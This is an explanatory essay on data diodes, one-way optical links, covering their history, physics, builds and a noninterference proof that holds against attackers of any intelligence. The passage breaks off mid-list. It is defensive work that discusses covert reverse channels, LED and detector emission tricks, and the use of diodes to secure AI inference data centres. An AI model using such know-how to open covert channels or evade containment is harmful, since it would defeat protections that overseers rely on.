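# Data diodes: can a physically one-way network link give security that no attacker's intelligence can defeat?

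## What is a data diode, and what is claimed for it?

A data diode is a device that lets data pass between two computer networks in only one direction, because it has no hardware for sending data the other way. It usually has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other, so the receiving end cannot send light back. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use data diodes to bring information into classified networks without letting secrets out, and nuclear power stations use them to send out readings without letting commands in. Most computer defences weaken as attackers get better at finding mistakes. Advocates say data diodes do not, because no human or machine can exploit hardware that is not there. If they are right, which is disputed, a cheap optical device gives security that no attacker's intelligence can defeat.

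### A rule and a missing wire

Traffic between two networks is usually controlled by a firewall. Networks carry data in packets, small chunks labelled with an origin and a destination, and a firewall is a program that checks each packet against a list of rules and drops the ones they forbid. An administrator can write rules that let data pass in only one direction. But the rules are stored in a computer's memory, where they can be changed. An attacker who finds a mistake in the firewall's program can craft a packet that triggers it, take control of the machine and rewrite the rules to let data pass in either direction.

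In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) distinguish data diodes from firewalls because a software flaw can change a firewall's rules but cannot add the transmitter that a diode lacks. They are worried about attacks that use zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet repaired. Zero-days take time and expertise to find, so attackers have tended to save them for valuable targets. Story and den Besten warn that AI is speeding up the search, which could expose many organisations that were not worth the effort before. Other software defences make attacks harder, but they also have flaws because they are programs too.

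Suppose an attacker already controls every computer on the sending side (the computers and network before the diode) and the receiving side (those after it). The attacker can order a receiving computer to reply, but the reply has no path back. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO), called the missing cable the essential part of the device. Stevens argued that without that cable, secrets on the receiving side cannot leak back through the link even if malicious software runs on both sides, and nobody needs to trust the remaining components. He accepted that an administrator could set up a firewall to do a similar job, but argued against relying on one because firewall bugs kept appearing on the security mailing lists of the time.

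An older way to keep a network safe from remote attack is to connect it to nothing, which engineers call an air gap. People behind the gap still need data from outside, so somebody ends up carrying it across by hand. *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, Nilsen's 1997 patent, describes how staff copied files onto a floppy disk at an open computer and walked the disk over to the secret one. The disk then counted as classified and could never go back into an open machine, so an office that moved a lot of data used up a lot of disks, and the data was always late. USB sticks have since replaced floppies, but Story and den Besten rate them as both cumbersome and insecure. A data diode transfers the data continuously, without anyone carrying it.

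### Which way to point it

Security engineers try to protect confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data and systems unaltered), and availability (keeping them working). Which of these a data diode protects depends on the direction in which it lets data flow, and it does not protect all three at once.

An inbound diode lets data into the protected network (the one that the diode is there to defend) and none out. An outbound diode lets data out of the protected network and none in. Westmacott (2003), in *Unidirectional Networking*, worked through the combinations for a remote attacker, meaning one who has no physical access to the protected computer:

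| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound diode (protected network only receives) | guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Outbound diode (protected network only sends) | not guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed |

A computer behind an inbound diode is invisible from outside. Westmacott notes that an attacker cannot even tell whether it is switched on. But the computer still receives data, some of which may be harmful. No instruction or flood of traffic can reach a computer behind an outbound diode, but any data it sends is disclosed to the outside.

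Inbound diodes suit classified networks. Stevens's prototype delivered email and files from a less secret network to a more secret one. Stevens also proposed copying web pages across, so that analysts could read them without revealing anything to the outside world. Westmacott suggested using a diode with a computer that collects activity logs from many other machines, because it must receive data constantly but does not need to send any.

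Outbound diodes suit machinery such as a power company's turbines, because managers want live figures from the turbines but nobody in the office should be able to control them. MITRE's *Directional Network Link*, an entry in a public catalogue of cyber defences, describes the same arrangement for industrial safety systems, where staff can view data through a diode but cannot alter the system behind it. Operators of such plants also rank the three properties differently from an office. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a paper for a professional security certificate, puts availability first for industrial networks, since a controller that misses its time window can endanger equipment and people. Stevens also suggested that a bank's tightly run central system could send copies of selected records to managers, regulators and customers, who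 could not alter the originals. For all such uses, Stevens said the two networks should have the same secrecy classification, because hostile code on a more secret network could use an outbound diode to send secrets out.

These two orientations match two classic rules of computer security, both from the 1970s. The Bell-LaPadula model, which concerns secrecy, gives every user or program *s* and every file *o* a secrecy level, written L(*s*) and L(*o*). A user may read a file only if L(*s*) ≥ L(*o*), and may write to it only if L(*o*) ≥ L(*s*). An officer with a high clearance may therefore read an unclassified memo but may not write in one, since a secret might slip into the text. Information can stay at the same level or move up through any chain of permitted reads and writes, but it can never move down.

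The Biba model protects integrity, and it reverses both inequalities. If I is the level of trustworthiness, a user *s* may read a file *o* only if I(*o*) ≥ I(*s*) and may write to it only if I(*s*) ≥ I(*o*). Information can then flow from more trusted systems to less trusted ones, but not the other way.

Software can enforce such rules inside one computer, but the software may have flaws. A diode enforces them between networks by the way it is built. If every machine on a network has the same level, and an inbound diode connects a low-secrecy network to a high-secrecy one, nothing anyone does on either network can send a secret down through that link. Story and den Besten write that confidentiality survives even if the machine holding the secrets is compromised, provided that information has no way to leave that machine. An outbound diode enforces Biba's rule in the same way.

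If a network is both more secret and more trusted than everything outside it, Bell-LaPadula forbids data to leave and Biba forbids data to enter, so obeying both rules requires an air gap. Installing a single diode on such a network means giving up one of the rules, Biba's if the diode lets data in or Bell-LaPadula's if it lets data out.

### From "digital diodes" to reactors

Scott mentions a belief that government bodies had one-way links in the early 1980s. The written record starts a little later, with Fred Cohen's *Designing provably correct information networks with digital diodes* (1988), which Stevens cites as early research on the same device under another name. Data diodes are still associated with the aim in that title, which is to build a network whose security can be proved rather than inferred, as with an ordinary network, from the fact that it hasn't failed yet.

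Australia's defence scientists turned the idea into equipment. Mark Anderson of DSTO invented a security system named STUBS in 1991 and was the principal inventor of its successor, Starlight, in 1992. Starlight let people at secure computers use open networks such as the internet without exposing their own networks. According to *Starlight*, a history by DSTO's successor, DST Group, the Tenix Group licensed the technology in 1996, and more than 4,500 devices were in daily use worldwide by October 2002. Customers included Australia's defence and foreign ministries, and the system also ran in the United States, Britain, Canada, Singapore and New Zealand. Stevens and a colleague, M. Pope, had also built an optical data diode, which they reported on in 1995. The 1999 report took up an alternative design, suggested but not tested in the 1995 report, that used parts anyone could buy. It also argued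 for outbound diodes, when most people thought of the device as a way to protect secrets.

Nilsen came to the idea through arms control work as an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Nilsen was developing ways to monitor nuclear material and needed to send the same unclassified readings to people on classified and unclassified computers. Nilsen's solution was a link with a light-emitting diode on one side and a photodetector on the other. The patent estimated that the hardware would cost under $100, excluding the computers. The first version was slow. According to Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, a summer student who needed more speed prompted a version that ran at 155 megabits per second. A new company, Owl Computing Technologies, obtained rights to the technology in 1998 and built its business on it.

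Military and nuclear customers are still the main users of data diodes. Story and den Besten find them mainly in networks for classified information and in nuclear power plants, and note that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations mention them often. Vendors describe a busy government market. Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* compares the devices to "one-way valves for data" and calls them common in US government systems, while BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* advertises a diode for moving data between security domains. Adoption is lower elsewhere, probably partly because of price. A commercial product can cost more than $100,000. Story and den Besten built the hardware for theirs from ordinary network parts for about $70, close to what Nilsen had predicted three decades earlier.

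Much of what the expensive products add is software. Ordinary network protocols require replies, which a one-way link cannot carry, so the vendor puts a computer on each side of the link to imitate the missing half of the exchange. Such a product is called a unidirectional gateway. NIST's *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists "data diode" and "unidirectional gateway" as synonyms, but NIST's *unidirectional gateway* defines the latter as a combination of hardware and software. The difference matters for security because only the hardware part has no program for an attacker to subvert.

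*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the US research organisation RAND, proposes a newer use for data diodes. They are among the main protections in its design for buildings that would run trained AI models while guarding them against the most advanced states.

### The strong claim

The strongest claim for data diodes is that they give an intelligence-independent guarantee, a security property that holds whatever the attacker knows, computes or invents, provided its stated conditions hold. A password gives no such guarantee, because a cleverer attacker guesses better. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that the limits of computation, information theory and physics would bind even an artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, and that engineers could build safeguards on those limits. They don't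 promise perfect defence, and their worked example concerns secret messages rather than network links, but a one-way link is an obvious candidate for the same approach.

Nilsen was already making absolute claims in the 1990s. The patent states that the arrangement does not let a secured computer send data to an unsecured one "under any circumstances". Nilsen told Sandia's own publication that the link "is literally 100 percent one-way" unless "your photodetector turns itself into a light bulb". Everything else depends on that physical condition, that the photodetector cannot emit light.

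Scott went further in 2015, describing data diodes as "inherently immune to misconfiguration, backdoors and vulnerabilities" because they are simple. This is a fair description of the direction of flow, since there is no setting to get wrong, but it is too strong as a claim about security more broadly. Scott cites Westmacott for the sentence, but Westmacott had claimed less, writing that the integrity of a receive-only machine "cannot be guaranteed" because an attacker who knew the machine well might still exploit a flaw in it. Scott also lists the Linux servers inside most commercial gateways as a weakness, since they need updates like any others. Two of the strengths Scott lists are labelled "security through obscurity", namely that most attacks assume two-way traffic and that hackers have trouble getting an industrial gateway to study. Those advantages are real, but they weaken against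 more capable attackers.

Vendors have since extended the claim to AI. *Can AI-Enabled Malware Bypass Data Diodes?*, an undated article from OPSWAT, which sells data diodes, concludes that even AI-powered malware "simply cannot cross" a correctly deployed diode, and that no malware could get past one "without bypassing physics itself". OPSWAT does state conditions, and admits that staff sometimes plug in a temporary two-way link for troubleshooting or overlook a cellular modem. The article also promises that exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system, will "hit a physical dead end". But the device it describes is an outbound diode, which sends light from the protected network to the outside and so leaves open the direction that exfiltration would take.

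Chris Rule of GME, an Australian electronics firm with a commercial relationship with Owl, made a similar mistake at a defence trade show in November 2026. *GME talks cyber security at MiLCIS* (Blenkin, 2026) reports him saying that a firewall "won't do the trick" for critical infrastructure, whereas a diode will stop a zero-day attack because it admits only data already known to be good. That describes a filter, which some vendors build into their products. The one-way hardware does not inspect data, so it will carry a zero-day attack in the permitted direction as readily as anything else.

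Critics of the strong claim reply that data sent in the permitted direction can still harm the system that receives it. They also say that attackers can target the computers, configuration and people around the link, even if the link itself is sound.

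## What does the physics of an optical link rule out?

An ordinary fibre-optic connection is a pair of one-way links. Each end has a transceiver, a small module with a transmit port and a receive port. A separate glass fibre runs from each transmit port to the receive port at the other end. A light-emitting diode (LED) or laser behind the transmit port turns electrical pulses into flashes of light. A photodetector behind the receive port produces a small current when light falls on it, which turns the flashes back into electrical pulses. Unplugging one of the two fibres makes the connection a data diode, and Stevens called this missing cable the essential part of the device.

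The method works only if the two halves of a transceiver are separate on the inside too. In *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*, Gleeson and Donovan describe making a laboratory equivalent of the diode used at a research reactor run by Australia's nuclear science agency. The reactor's control system sends readings to nearby experiments over a link that lets nothing back. They took apart a pluggable transceiver and saw the light source and its driving circuit on one side of the board, the light sensor and its circuit on the other, and a clear electrical gap between them.

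### Keeping the sender lit

Unplugging a fibre causes a practical problem because most network equipment treats a dark receive port as a sign of a broken cable. Stevens's sending transceiver would not work unless it received a carrier signal, the light that a transceiver emits whenever it is switched on, even when it has no data to send. Fast Ethernet, the 100-megabit network standard, includes a feature called Far End Fault that deliberately makes a device stop emitting when it stops receiving, so that both directions fail together. A builder notes on GitHub that this feature is unsuitable for a data diode, and that some devices have a small switch to turn it off.

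Stevens solved this by adding a third transceiver just to shine light into the sender's empty receive port. Modifying the sender to run without the light would also have worked, but a third transceiver was cheaper.

The extra transceiver has to belong to the sending side. If it sat on the receiving side, software there could signal the sending side by switching the transceiver's light on and off. Gleeson and Donovan therefore advise mounting it on the sending side's equipment or powering it from there. A receiving computer that controlled the power could still signal slowly by making the sender's link go down and come up again. Stevens suggested drawing the power from the cable to the sending computer's own network card.

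Gleeson and Donovan also had to turn off two features of their network switches. The first was speed negotiation, where the two ends agree on how fast to run, because it can never finish if one end cannot answer. The second was a safety feature that looks for one-way links and shuts them down. Leaving either one on would stop the diode from working, but it would not let data travel back.

### The $70 version

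Story and den Besten did without a third transceiver. They used two media converters, small boxes that join a copper network cable to a pair of fibres, and a splitter, a passive optical part that divides incoming light between two outputs. Following instructions from an open-source project called OSDD, they connected them like this:

1. A fibre runs from the sending converter's transmit port to the splitter's input.
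2. One output of the splitter runs to the receiving converter's receive port. This is the path that carries data.
3. The other output runs back to the sending converter's own receive port.
4. A piece of electrical tape covers the receiving converter's transmit port.

The loop in the third step replaces Stevens's extra transceiver. It uses the sender's own light to keep the link up. Without it, Ethernet's automatic negotiation fails and the sender transmits nothing. The loop gives the receiving side no way to reply, because all the light it is meant to carry starts at the sender.

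The receiving converter still has a working transmitter, which shines at the back of the tape. The missing fibre is the main barrier to reverse transfer, although Story and den Besten credit the tape with making it physically impossible. Without a fibre, light from the transmitter would have to cross the room and get into a receive port that already has a plug in it. The main drawback of using complete converters is that someone with a spare fibre could turn the diode back into an ordinary link in under a minute, so the builder has to keep people away from it.

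Commercial makers go further and remove or disable the spare transmitter. OPSWAT (2024) describes modified transceivers in its NetWall OD-101, one that can only transmit and one that can only receive. The Danish company Arbit Cyber Defence Systems uses a purpose-built receiving module whose input has "no light emitting capability", according to its *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025), the document against which evaluators judged the product. The module contains no software or firmware, and it turns light pulses into electrical ones without reading the packets they make up.

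BAE Systems puts the barrier in a separate box between the two servers. A single fibre brings light into the box, electronics pass the signal from input to output, and a second light source sends it on through another single fibre. If the receiving server shone light back up its fibre, the light would hit the box's transmitter. To reach the sending server, it would still have to get past the electronics and out through the box's detector.

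The same principle works without fibre. The do-it-yourself plans in *TTL Data Diode (PCB)* use optocouplers, chips in which an LED faces a light sensor across a tiny insulating gap. An attacker who reprograms the serial adapters on either side to run in reverse still cannot send data back, because the LED and the sensor stay where they are.

### What stops light from going backwards

An optical data diode is one-way because it has a light source at one end of the fibre and only a detector at the other. The fibre itself carries light equally well in both directions, so it could carry a reply as readily as the original message. *Arbit Data Diode* (2021), a white paper for customers from Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, lists the product's backflow as "None (secured by the laws of physics)". This is roughly right, but it's easy to misread as a claim that physics stops light from travelling the wrong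 way along the fibre.

The protection depends partly on physics, because nobody can signal through a fibre without changing the light in it. It also depends on engineers making sure that the receiving end has no light source, and they can get that wrong.

Vendors sometimes confuse an ordinary light source and detector with an optical isolator, a component that uses a magnetic field to pass light one way and block it the other way. An OPSWAT article on AI hacking says an optical diode is built on an "optical isolator" that passes light in one direction only. The parts it then describes, which turn electrical signals into light and back again, match an ordinary light source and detector. None of the designs above relies on an isolator. A true isolator would be a weaker foundation because it greatly dims backward light but doesn't remove all of it, though it could still be a sensible extra.

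Stevens reduced the guarantee to two conditions:

1. No fibre joins the transmit port on the receiving side to the receive port on the sending side.
2. Nobody has tampered with the receiving side's transceiver, and in particular nobody has swapped its detector for a part that can both transmit and receive.

Stevens expected both to be easy to verify, the first just by looking. The second is harder to check when the suspect part is a chip smaller than a grain of rice.

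Arbit's rule is stricter. It forbids any process that turns an electrical signal on the receiving side into an optical signal at the input. It does allow light that enters through the input to go back out the same way, which is realistic because every glass surface reflects a little. The reflection is harmless if it contains only what the sender sent.

But an attacker on the receiving side who could change how strongly the detector reflects could signal with the sender's own light, without needing a light source. Stevens's second condition does not clearly cover this case, since the original detector would still be in place and would emit nothing. Arbit's rule does cover it, because the changes in reflection would begin as an electrical signal on the receiving side. The effect would probably be tiny in a real detector, but having no emitter is a slightly weaker condition than having no way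 to affect the light.

### Why single-fibre links and copper cables are unsuitable

Some fibre equipment uses one fibre for both directions. Stevens warned against devices in which the transmitter and receiver share a single optical interface. Such a link has no second fibre to remove, and there is a light source at each end of the only one. It would be one-way only while the receiving device kept its source switched off, so its security would depend on a rule, like those a firewall enforces, rather than on missing hardware.

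Copper Ethernet cable has a similar weakness. It contains four twisted pairs of wires, and standards up to 100 megabits per second use one pair for each direction. Gleeson and Donovan accept that cutting every wire except the transmitting pair could make the link one-way, but they stress that any other wire left intact could become a covert return path. Faster standards send and receive on all four pairs at once, so no pair only transmits.

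Even at the slower speed, copper gives less assurance than fibre. Modern network chips can swap the roles of their pins so that either of two types of cable will work. In principle, the receiving chip could therefore start transmitting on the one remaining pair, and the sending chip could start receiving on it. Gleeson and Donovan point out that nobody can tell by looking at a pin whether it can both send and receive. In a two-fibre transceiver, by contrast, the light source and the detector are visibly different parts.

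### Can a photodetector turn into a light bulb?

The one exception that Nilsen mentioned to Sandia National Laboratories, a photodetector that becomes a light bulb, is less far-fetched than it sounds, because LEDs and photodetectors are similar devices. Each contains a junction between two kinds of semiconductor. When current flows forward through the junction, electrons drop across an energy gap and can release the difference as light. When light of sufficient energy hits the junction, it lifts electrons back across the gap and produces a current. Manufacturers optimise each part for one of these effects, but the other is still present.

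In *Very Low-Cost Sensing and Communication Using Bidirectional LEDs*, Dietz, Yerazunis and Leigh (2003) describe a circuit that uses the same LED to emit and detect light. They wanted a remote control whose backlight would come on only in the dark, and realised that the backlight's LED could measure the light in the room. Their circuit connects the LED between two pins of a microcontroller. To emit light, the pins drive current forwards through the LED. To detect it, they first apply about 5 volts backwards, which charges the LED, and then one pin switches to measuring the voltage as light drains the charge. In ordinary room light, the voltage stayed above the pin's threshold of about 1.5 volts for the whole 100 microseconds of a measurement, while light from another LED pulled it below.

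They then pointed two such LEDs at each other and had them take turns flashing, with a long pulse for a one and a short pulse for a zero. The LEDs exchanged about 250 bits per second in each direction over roughly three centimetres. *IT Security*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports that researchers later sent data into ordinary office devices at 18.2 kilobits per second from up to 25 metres away by aiming a laser at their built-in LEDs.

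These experiments show that a light source can also detect light. A reverse signal through a data diode would also need a detector that emits light, which is the part Nilsen was joking about. Some detectors do. A photodetector glows when current flows forwards through it, very feebly if it is made of silicon and more strongly if it is made of the compound semiconductors used in long-distance fibre links. Avalanche photodiodes, an especially sensitive type, give off a little light when they register a signal, which is a known worry in quantum cryptography.

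A faint glow is harmless unless the attacker can control it. To send a message, software on the receiving side would have to vary the glow in time with the data, by driving a forward current through the detector or disturbing it in some other way. A normal receiver has no circuit for this. It holds the detector at a reverse voltage and only amplifies its output. As one of its measures against leaks, Arbit requires a 3.3-volt supply, plus or minus 5%, to keep the parts within their specification. An attacker who could push the supply far outside that range might make the detector behave in ways its designers never examined.

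A reverse channel also needs a detector at the sending end. In Stevens's layout, light coming back up the fibre reaches a light source, so an attacker would have to use that source as a detector. "Oops! Had the silly thing in reverse" (Loughry, 2019) examines how this can be done with LEDs. Older equipment had a driver chip or transistor between the processor and each LED, which an attacker would have had to rewire. Many newer devices connect indicator LEDs directly to pins that software can switch from output to input, so malware alone is enough. Loughry took ten LEDs at random from a junk box and shone three lasers and a white LED at them. Seven responded strongly. However, these were indicator LEDs on bare pins, while the laser in a fibre transmitter normally has a driver circuit in front of it. Loughry lists one-way buffering of that sort among the countermeasures.

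The colour of the light is another obstacle. A junction emits light with roughly the energy of its own gap and absorbs only light with at least that energy. If *E*ₛ is the gap of the light source and *E*ₔ is the gap of the detector, the forward link requires *E*ₛ ≥ *E*ₔ. The source can pick up the detector's glow only if *E*ₔ ≥ *E*ₛ. Both conditions hold only when the gaps are equal, as they were for the matching LEDs of Dietz and colleagues.

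The laser and detector in a fibre link usually have unequal band gaps. One of BAE Systems' models uses 1,300-nanometre light, whose photons each have an energy of about 0.95 electronvolts. Indium gallium arsenide, a common detector material for that wavelength, has a gap of about 0.75 electronvolts, so it would glow at around 1,650 nanometres. A 1,300-nanometre laser would absorb hardly any of that light.

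This rule is helpful but isn't a proof. Contrary to the rule, Loughry's blue LED reacted to a red laser, and Loughry found no straightforward relationship between the colour an LED emits and the colours it detects. Many laser transmitters also contain a small detector behind the laser to keep its brightness steady, and some modules report the detector's reading to software. Incoming light that passed through the laser without being absorbed could reach this detector.

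The $70 build is a little weaker than Stevens's on this point because its glass splitter works in both directions. Light from the receiving end would mostly go to the sender's laser, but some would reflect off the connectors there, pass back through the splitter and follow the loop to the sender's photodetector, which is working and has working electronics. It would arrive buried under the sender's own far brighter light. In Stevens's layout, no glass connects the receiving side to the sender's photodetector.

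A fairly simple experiment could measure any reverse signal. Somebody would drive the receiving side as hard as its circuits allow and use the most sensitive detector available to look for changes in the light at the other end of the fibre. Makers do not advertise such results. BAE Systems' data sheet lists wavelengths, data rates and storage temperatures, but no upper limit on reverse light, and Arbit's security target has none either. Story and den Besten sent terabytes through their diode, but they were studying packet loss in the forward direction. The case against a reverse signal therefore rests on the design, and that case is strong. An attacker confined to software would need a detector that can emit light, a circuit that can drive it, and something at the sending end that can both respond to the light and report it. A competent designer can leave out the drive circuit, which software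 on the receiving computers cannot replace.

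## Why would an attacker's intelligence make no difference?

Suppose a data diode works as designed, so that nothing on the receiving side can change the light that reaches the sending side's equipment. An attacker controls the computers on both sides and wants to send a secret from the receiving side back to the sending side. Advocates of data diodes say it makes no difference whether the attacker is a teenager, a national intelligence agency or a machine far cleverer than any human. Their case is strongest when stated in terms of two bodies of theory, one about secure computer systems and one about communication.

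### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a property called noninterference. X is noninterfering with Y if nothing X does can influence what Y sees afterwards (Rushby, 1992, *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*). A data diode is meant to make the receiving side noninterfering with the sending side.

Rushby's formal definition of noninterference in effect compares two runs of a system from the same starting point. The first run includes everything both sides did, in order, since the system started. The second leaves out the receiving side's actions. Noninterference holds if the sending side sees exactly the same thing in both runs, for every possible list of actions. An ordinary network link fails this test because leaving out the receiving side's actions also removes its replies, which changes what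 the sending side sees. A computer sending through a diode never gets replies, so leaving out the receiver's actions changes nothing it sees.

An attacker's intelligence makes no difference because the definition covers every possible list of actions, and carrying out any plan, however the attacker came up with it, means performing one of those lists. Nobody could check every list, but Rushby proves a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which shows that checking single steps is enough. For a diode, an engineer would have to show that no single action on the receiving side changes the state of the sending side, and that what the sending side sees and does next depends only on its own state and inputs. If this is true of every single step, it is true of two steps, then three, and so on for a plan of any length.

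Noninterference is stricter than the Bell-LaPadula rules, which only govern who may read and write what. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, notes that even an error message refusing access to a file can carry information. A hostile program with access to secrets could create a file to signal a one and delete it to signal a zero. An outsider who asked for the file would see either "access denied" or "no such file", and would learn one bit without reading anything forbidden. This is a covert channel, a means of passing information that nobody designed for communication. It violates noninterference because the program's actions change what the outsider sees.

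### From no influence to no information

Real equipment is noisy, so it helps to restate the property in probabilities. Let *a* be anything the sending side might observe and *b* anything the receiving side might do. Noninterference then means that, for every *a* and *b*,

P(*a* | *b*) = P(*a*)

In words, the chance that the sending side observes *a* is the same whether or not the receiving side does *b*. Observations have to include everything the sending side could measure, such as how long an operation took. McLean points out in *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) that such a condition rules out timing channels only if timing counts as an observation.

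The formula is slightly too strict, because data flowing forwards also creates correlations. Suppose the sending computer picks a random number, sends it through the diode and displays it a minute later. Anyone who reads the number on the receiving side can predict the display, so P(*a* | *b*) and P(*a*) differ even though nothing has travelled back. McLean gives a similar example, in which a system writes each entry to a secret audit file before writing it to a public one. The public file matches the earlier contents of the secret file, but the secret file didn't cause the match. McLean concludes that a leak requires causal influence as well as correlation, and suggests a different test. Once the observing side's own past is known, the other side's past should not help to predict what the observing side sees next. The random number passes this test, because it was already part of the sending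 computer's past. For a diode, the simple formula is enough if *b* is a message that the attacker chooses freely and that the sending side doesn't already know.

Information theory measures how much of such a message gets through. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, defines the mutual information between two quantities as the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If *B* is the receiving side's message and *A* is everything the sending side observes, then

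I(*B*; *A*) = H(*B*) − H(*B* | *A*)

where H is uncertainty in bits. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 equally likely values, or about 13.3 bits of uncertainty. If *A* is independent of the PIN, the uncertainty is still 13.3 bits after someone has studied *A*, so the mutual information is zero. Millen proved the general result, that noninterference makes the mutual information zero as long as the message is independent of everyone else's inputs.

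An attacker on the receiving side could try to find a better way of encoding the message. Millen compares a Trojan horse, a hostile program hidden inside a trusted system, to an engineer looking for the best code for a noisy telephone line. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) defines a channel's capacity as the largest mutual information that any choice of inputs can achieve, which is also the upper limit on how fast anyone can send information reliably, whatever code they use. If the capacity is zero, no code can send any information.

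The attacker could also be clever on the sending side, by running some brilliant analysis on whatever the computers there observe. The data-processing inequality shows why this fails. Let *Z* be the output of any program that takes *A* as its input. The inequality is

I(*B*; *Z*) ≤ I(*B*; *A*)

Chodrow's proof is short. The information that *A* and *Z* together contain about *B* can be split in two ways:

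I(*B*; *A*, *Z*) = I(*B*; *Z*) + I(*B*; *A* | *Z*) = I(*B*; *A*) + I(*B*; *Z* | *A*)

The last term is zero, because someone who already has *A* learns nothing more from a calculation based on *A* alone. I(*B*; *A* | *Z*) cannot be negative, so I(*B*; *Z*) is at most I(*B*; *A*). If I(*B*; *A*) is zero, the program's output contains no information about the message either. This holds for any program, including one nobody has thought of yet.

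So an attacker who has to guess the PIN from the sending side has the same one in 10,000 chance before and after the analysis. A clever attacker might do better by knowing that people like to use their birthdays, but that knowledge didn't come through the diode, and no diode can stop attackers from reasoning about what they already know.

This helps explain Stevens's claim that confidentiality survives malicious software on both sides of the diode. The two programs can have the same designer, a prearranged code and unlimited computing power, but they still have no channel for sending secrets out of the protected network.

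### Why zero matters

Any leak, even a fraction of a bit, violates noninterference. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a specialist in covert channels objected that this standard is often irrelevant in practice, where what matters is whether an attacker can set up a channel that keeps working and yields a lot of information. That is sensible advice for someone deciding which leak in an ordinary computer to fix first.

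A limit on the leak rate is less helpful when the attacker's ability is unknown. A leak of one bit per hour is harmless if the attacker needs to copy a database, but it would deliver a 128-bit encryption key in under a week. Even if the long-run average rate is zero, a short password can still get out, as when each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. Moskowitz and Kang warn in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough to judge a covert channel. A working diode meets a stronger standard because it returns no information at all, however long the attacker waits.

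### Bugs, ciphers and missing parts

A firewall, a cipher and a data diode can all keep a secret from an outsider, but they differ in what a cleverer outsider could discover.

With a firewall, the outsider could discover a bug that has been in the program all along.

An attacker might break a cipher by discovering a faster way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. An encrypted message usually contains all the information needed to recover the original. If somebody encrypts a long English letter with a 128-bit key, almost certainly only one key will turn it back into readable English, so an attacker with unlimited time could try every key and recognise the right one. The mutual information between the letter and its encrypted version is therefore far from zero, and the letter is safe only because the search would take too long.

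Nobody has proved that such shortcuts don't exist. benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, explains that most cryptography depends on problems that are easy to pose and seem hard to solve, such as factoring the product of two large primes, and that someone could in principle find an easy method tomorrow. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, argues that RSA and elliptic-curve systems, which let strangers communicate securely over the internet, have a lot of mathematical structure for a new discovery to exploit, while AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, has less. Newer lattice-based systems seem able to resist quantum computers, but Cook sees no reason they should be immune to new mathematics.

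AI has started to find such shortcuts. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, by the AI company Anthropic, reported that the company's researchers had used one of its models to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The model also found a better attack on a simplified version of the AES cipher. That version has seven rounds of scrambling, while the full 128-bit cipher has ten, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither result affected a system in use.

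On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the public is in no immediate danger and that NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected, but both are rushing to move their own systems to those standards, mostly in the first half of 2027. A week earlier, Cook had suggested that AI labs might not have a secret way to break public-key cryptography, because an attack needs a new idea and so takes more creativity than proving a theorem that most people already believe.

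According to the announcement, the weaknesses "have always existed". Nobody had changed the algorithms or stolen a key. The protection had been weaker all along than the people relying on it thought, and they found out only when a more capable mathematician came along. People come to trust ciphers that survive attempts to break them, as Anthropic and OpenAI say themselves. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, hoped that at best AI would strengthen this process by giving people real confidence in whichever hard problems survive. That could well happen, but a record of surviving past attackers is only indirect evidence about a future attacker who is better than all of them.

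With a diode, a cleverer outsider has nothing comparable to discover, because the sending side holds nothing that depends on the secret, not even a scrambled copy that a better method could unscramble.

### The one-time pad

A few ciphers, such as the one-time pad, share this advantage. The sender adds a random key bit to each bit of the message, counting one plus one as zero, and the recipient adds the same key bit again to undo the change. If each key bit is equally likely to be a zero or a one, so is each encrypted bit, whatever the message was. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every key, but would recover every possible message of that length and have no way to tell which is real.

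Millen analysed a tiny machine that works by the same arithmetic. One user flips a switch to send a signal, another looks at the switch, and a third flips it unpredictably. If *q* is the chance that the third user's flips cancel out, the capacity of the channel is 1 − H(*q*) bits for each look at the switch. The capacity is zero when *q* is exactly 0.5 and about 0.53 bits when *q* is 0.9. An observer who knows all of the third user's flips gets the full bit every time.

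A one-time pad likewise fails if the key is biased or an attacker learns it. It also fails if the key is used twice, because the proof of its security holds only when each key is used once. Soviet suppliers broke that condition in the 1940s by duplicating some of their pads, and American codebreakers read parts of many messages as a result.

Millen's machine also shows how noninterference differs from secrecy. Even when random flips hide the signal completely, the signaller's flips change what the observer sees, so noninterference fails. Millen calls noninterference "pessimistic" because it allows for an attacker who may know or control everyone else's inputs. This helps a defender who doesn't know how capable the attacker is. A diode has no key for an attacker to learn, unlike the pad, which is secure only while the attacker doesn't know its key.

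### The conditions

The argument so far has the form "if these conditions hold, no information returns through this link". An attacker cannot break the step from the conditions to the conclusion, because it is a theorem. The conditions are another matter. For a network that depends on an optical data diode, they are:

1. No signal on the receiving side can put light into the fibre, or alter light already in it, in a way that the sending side could detect.
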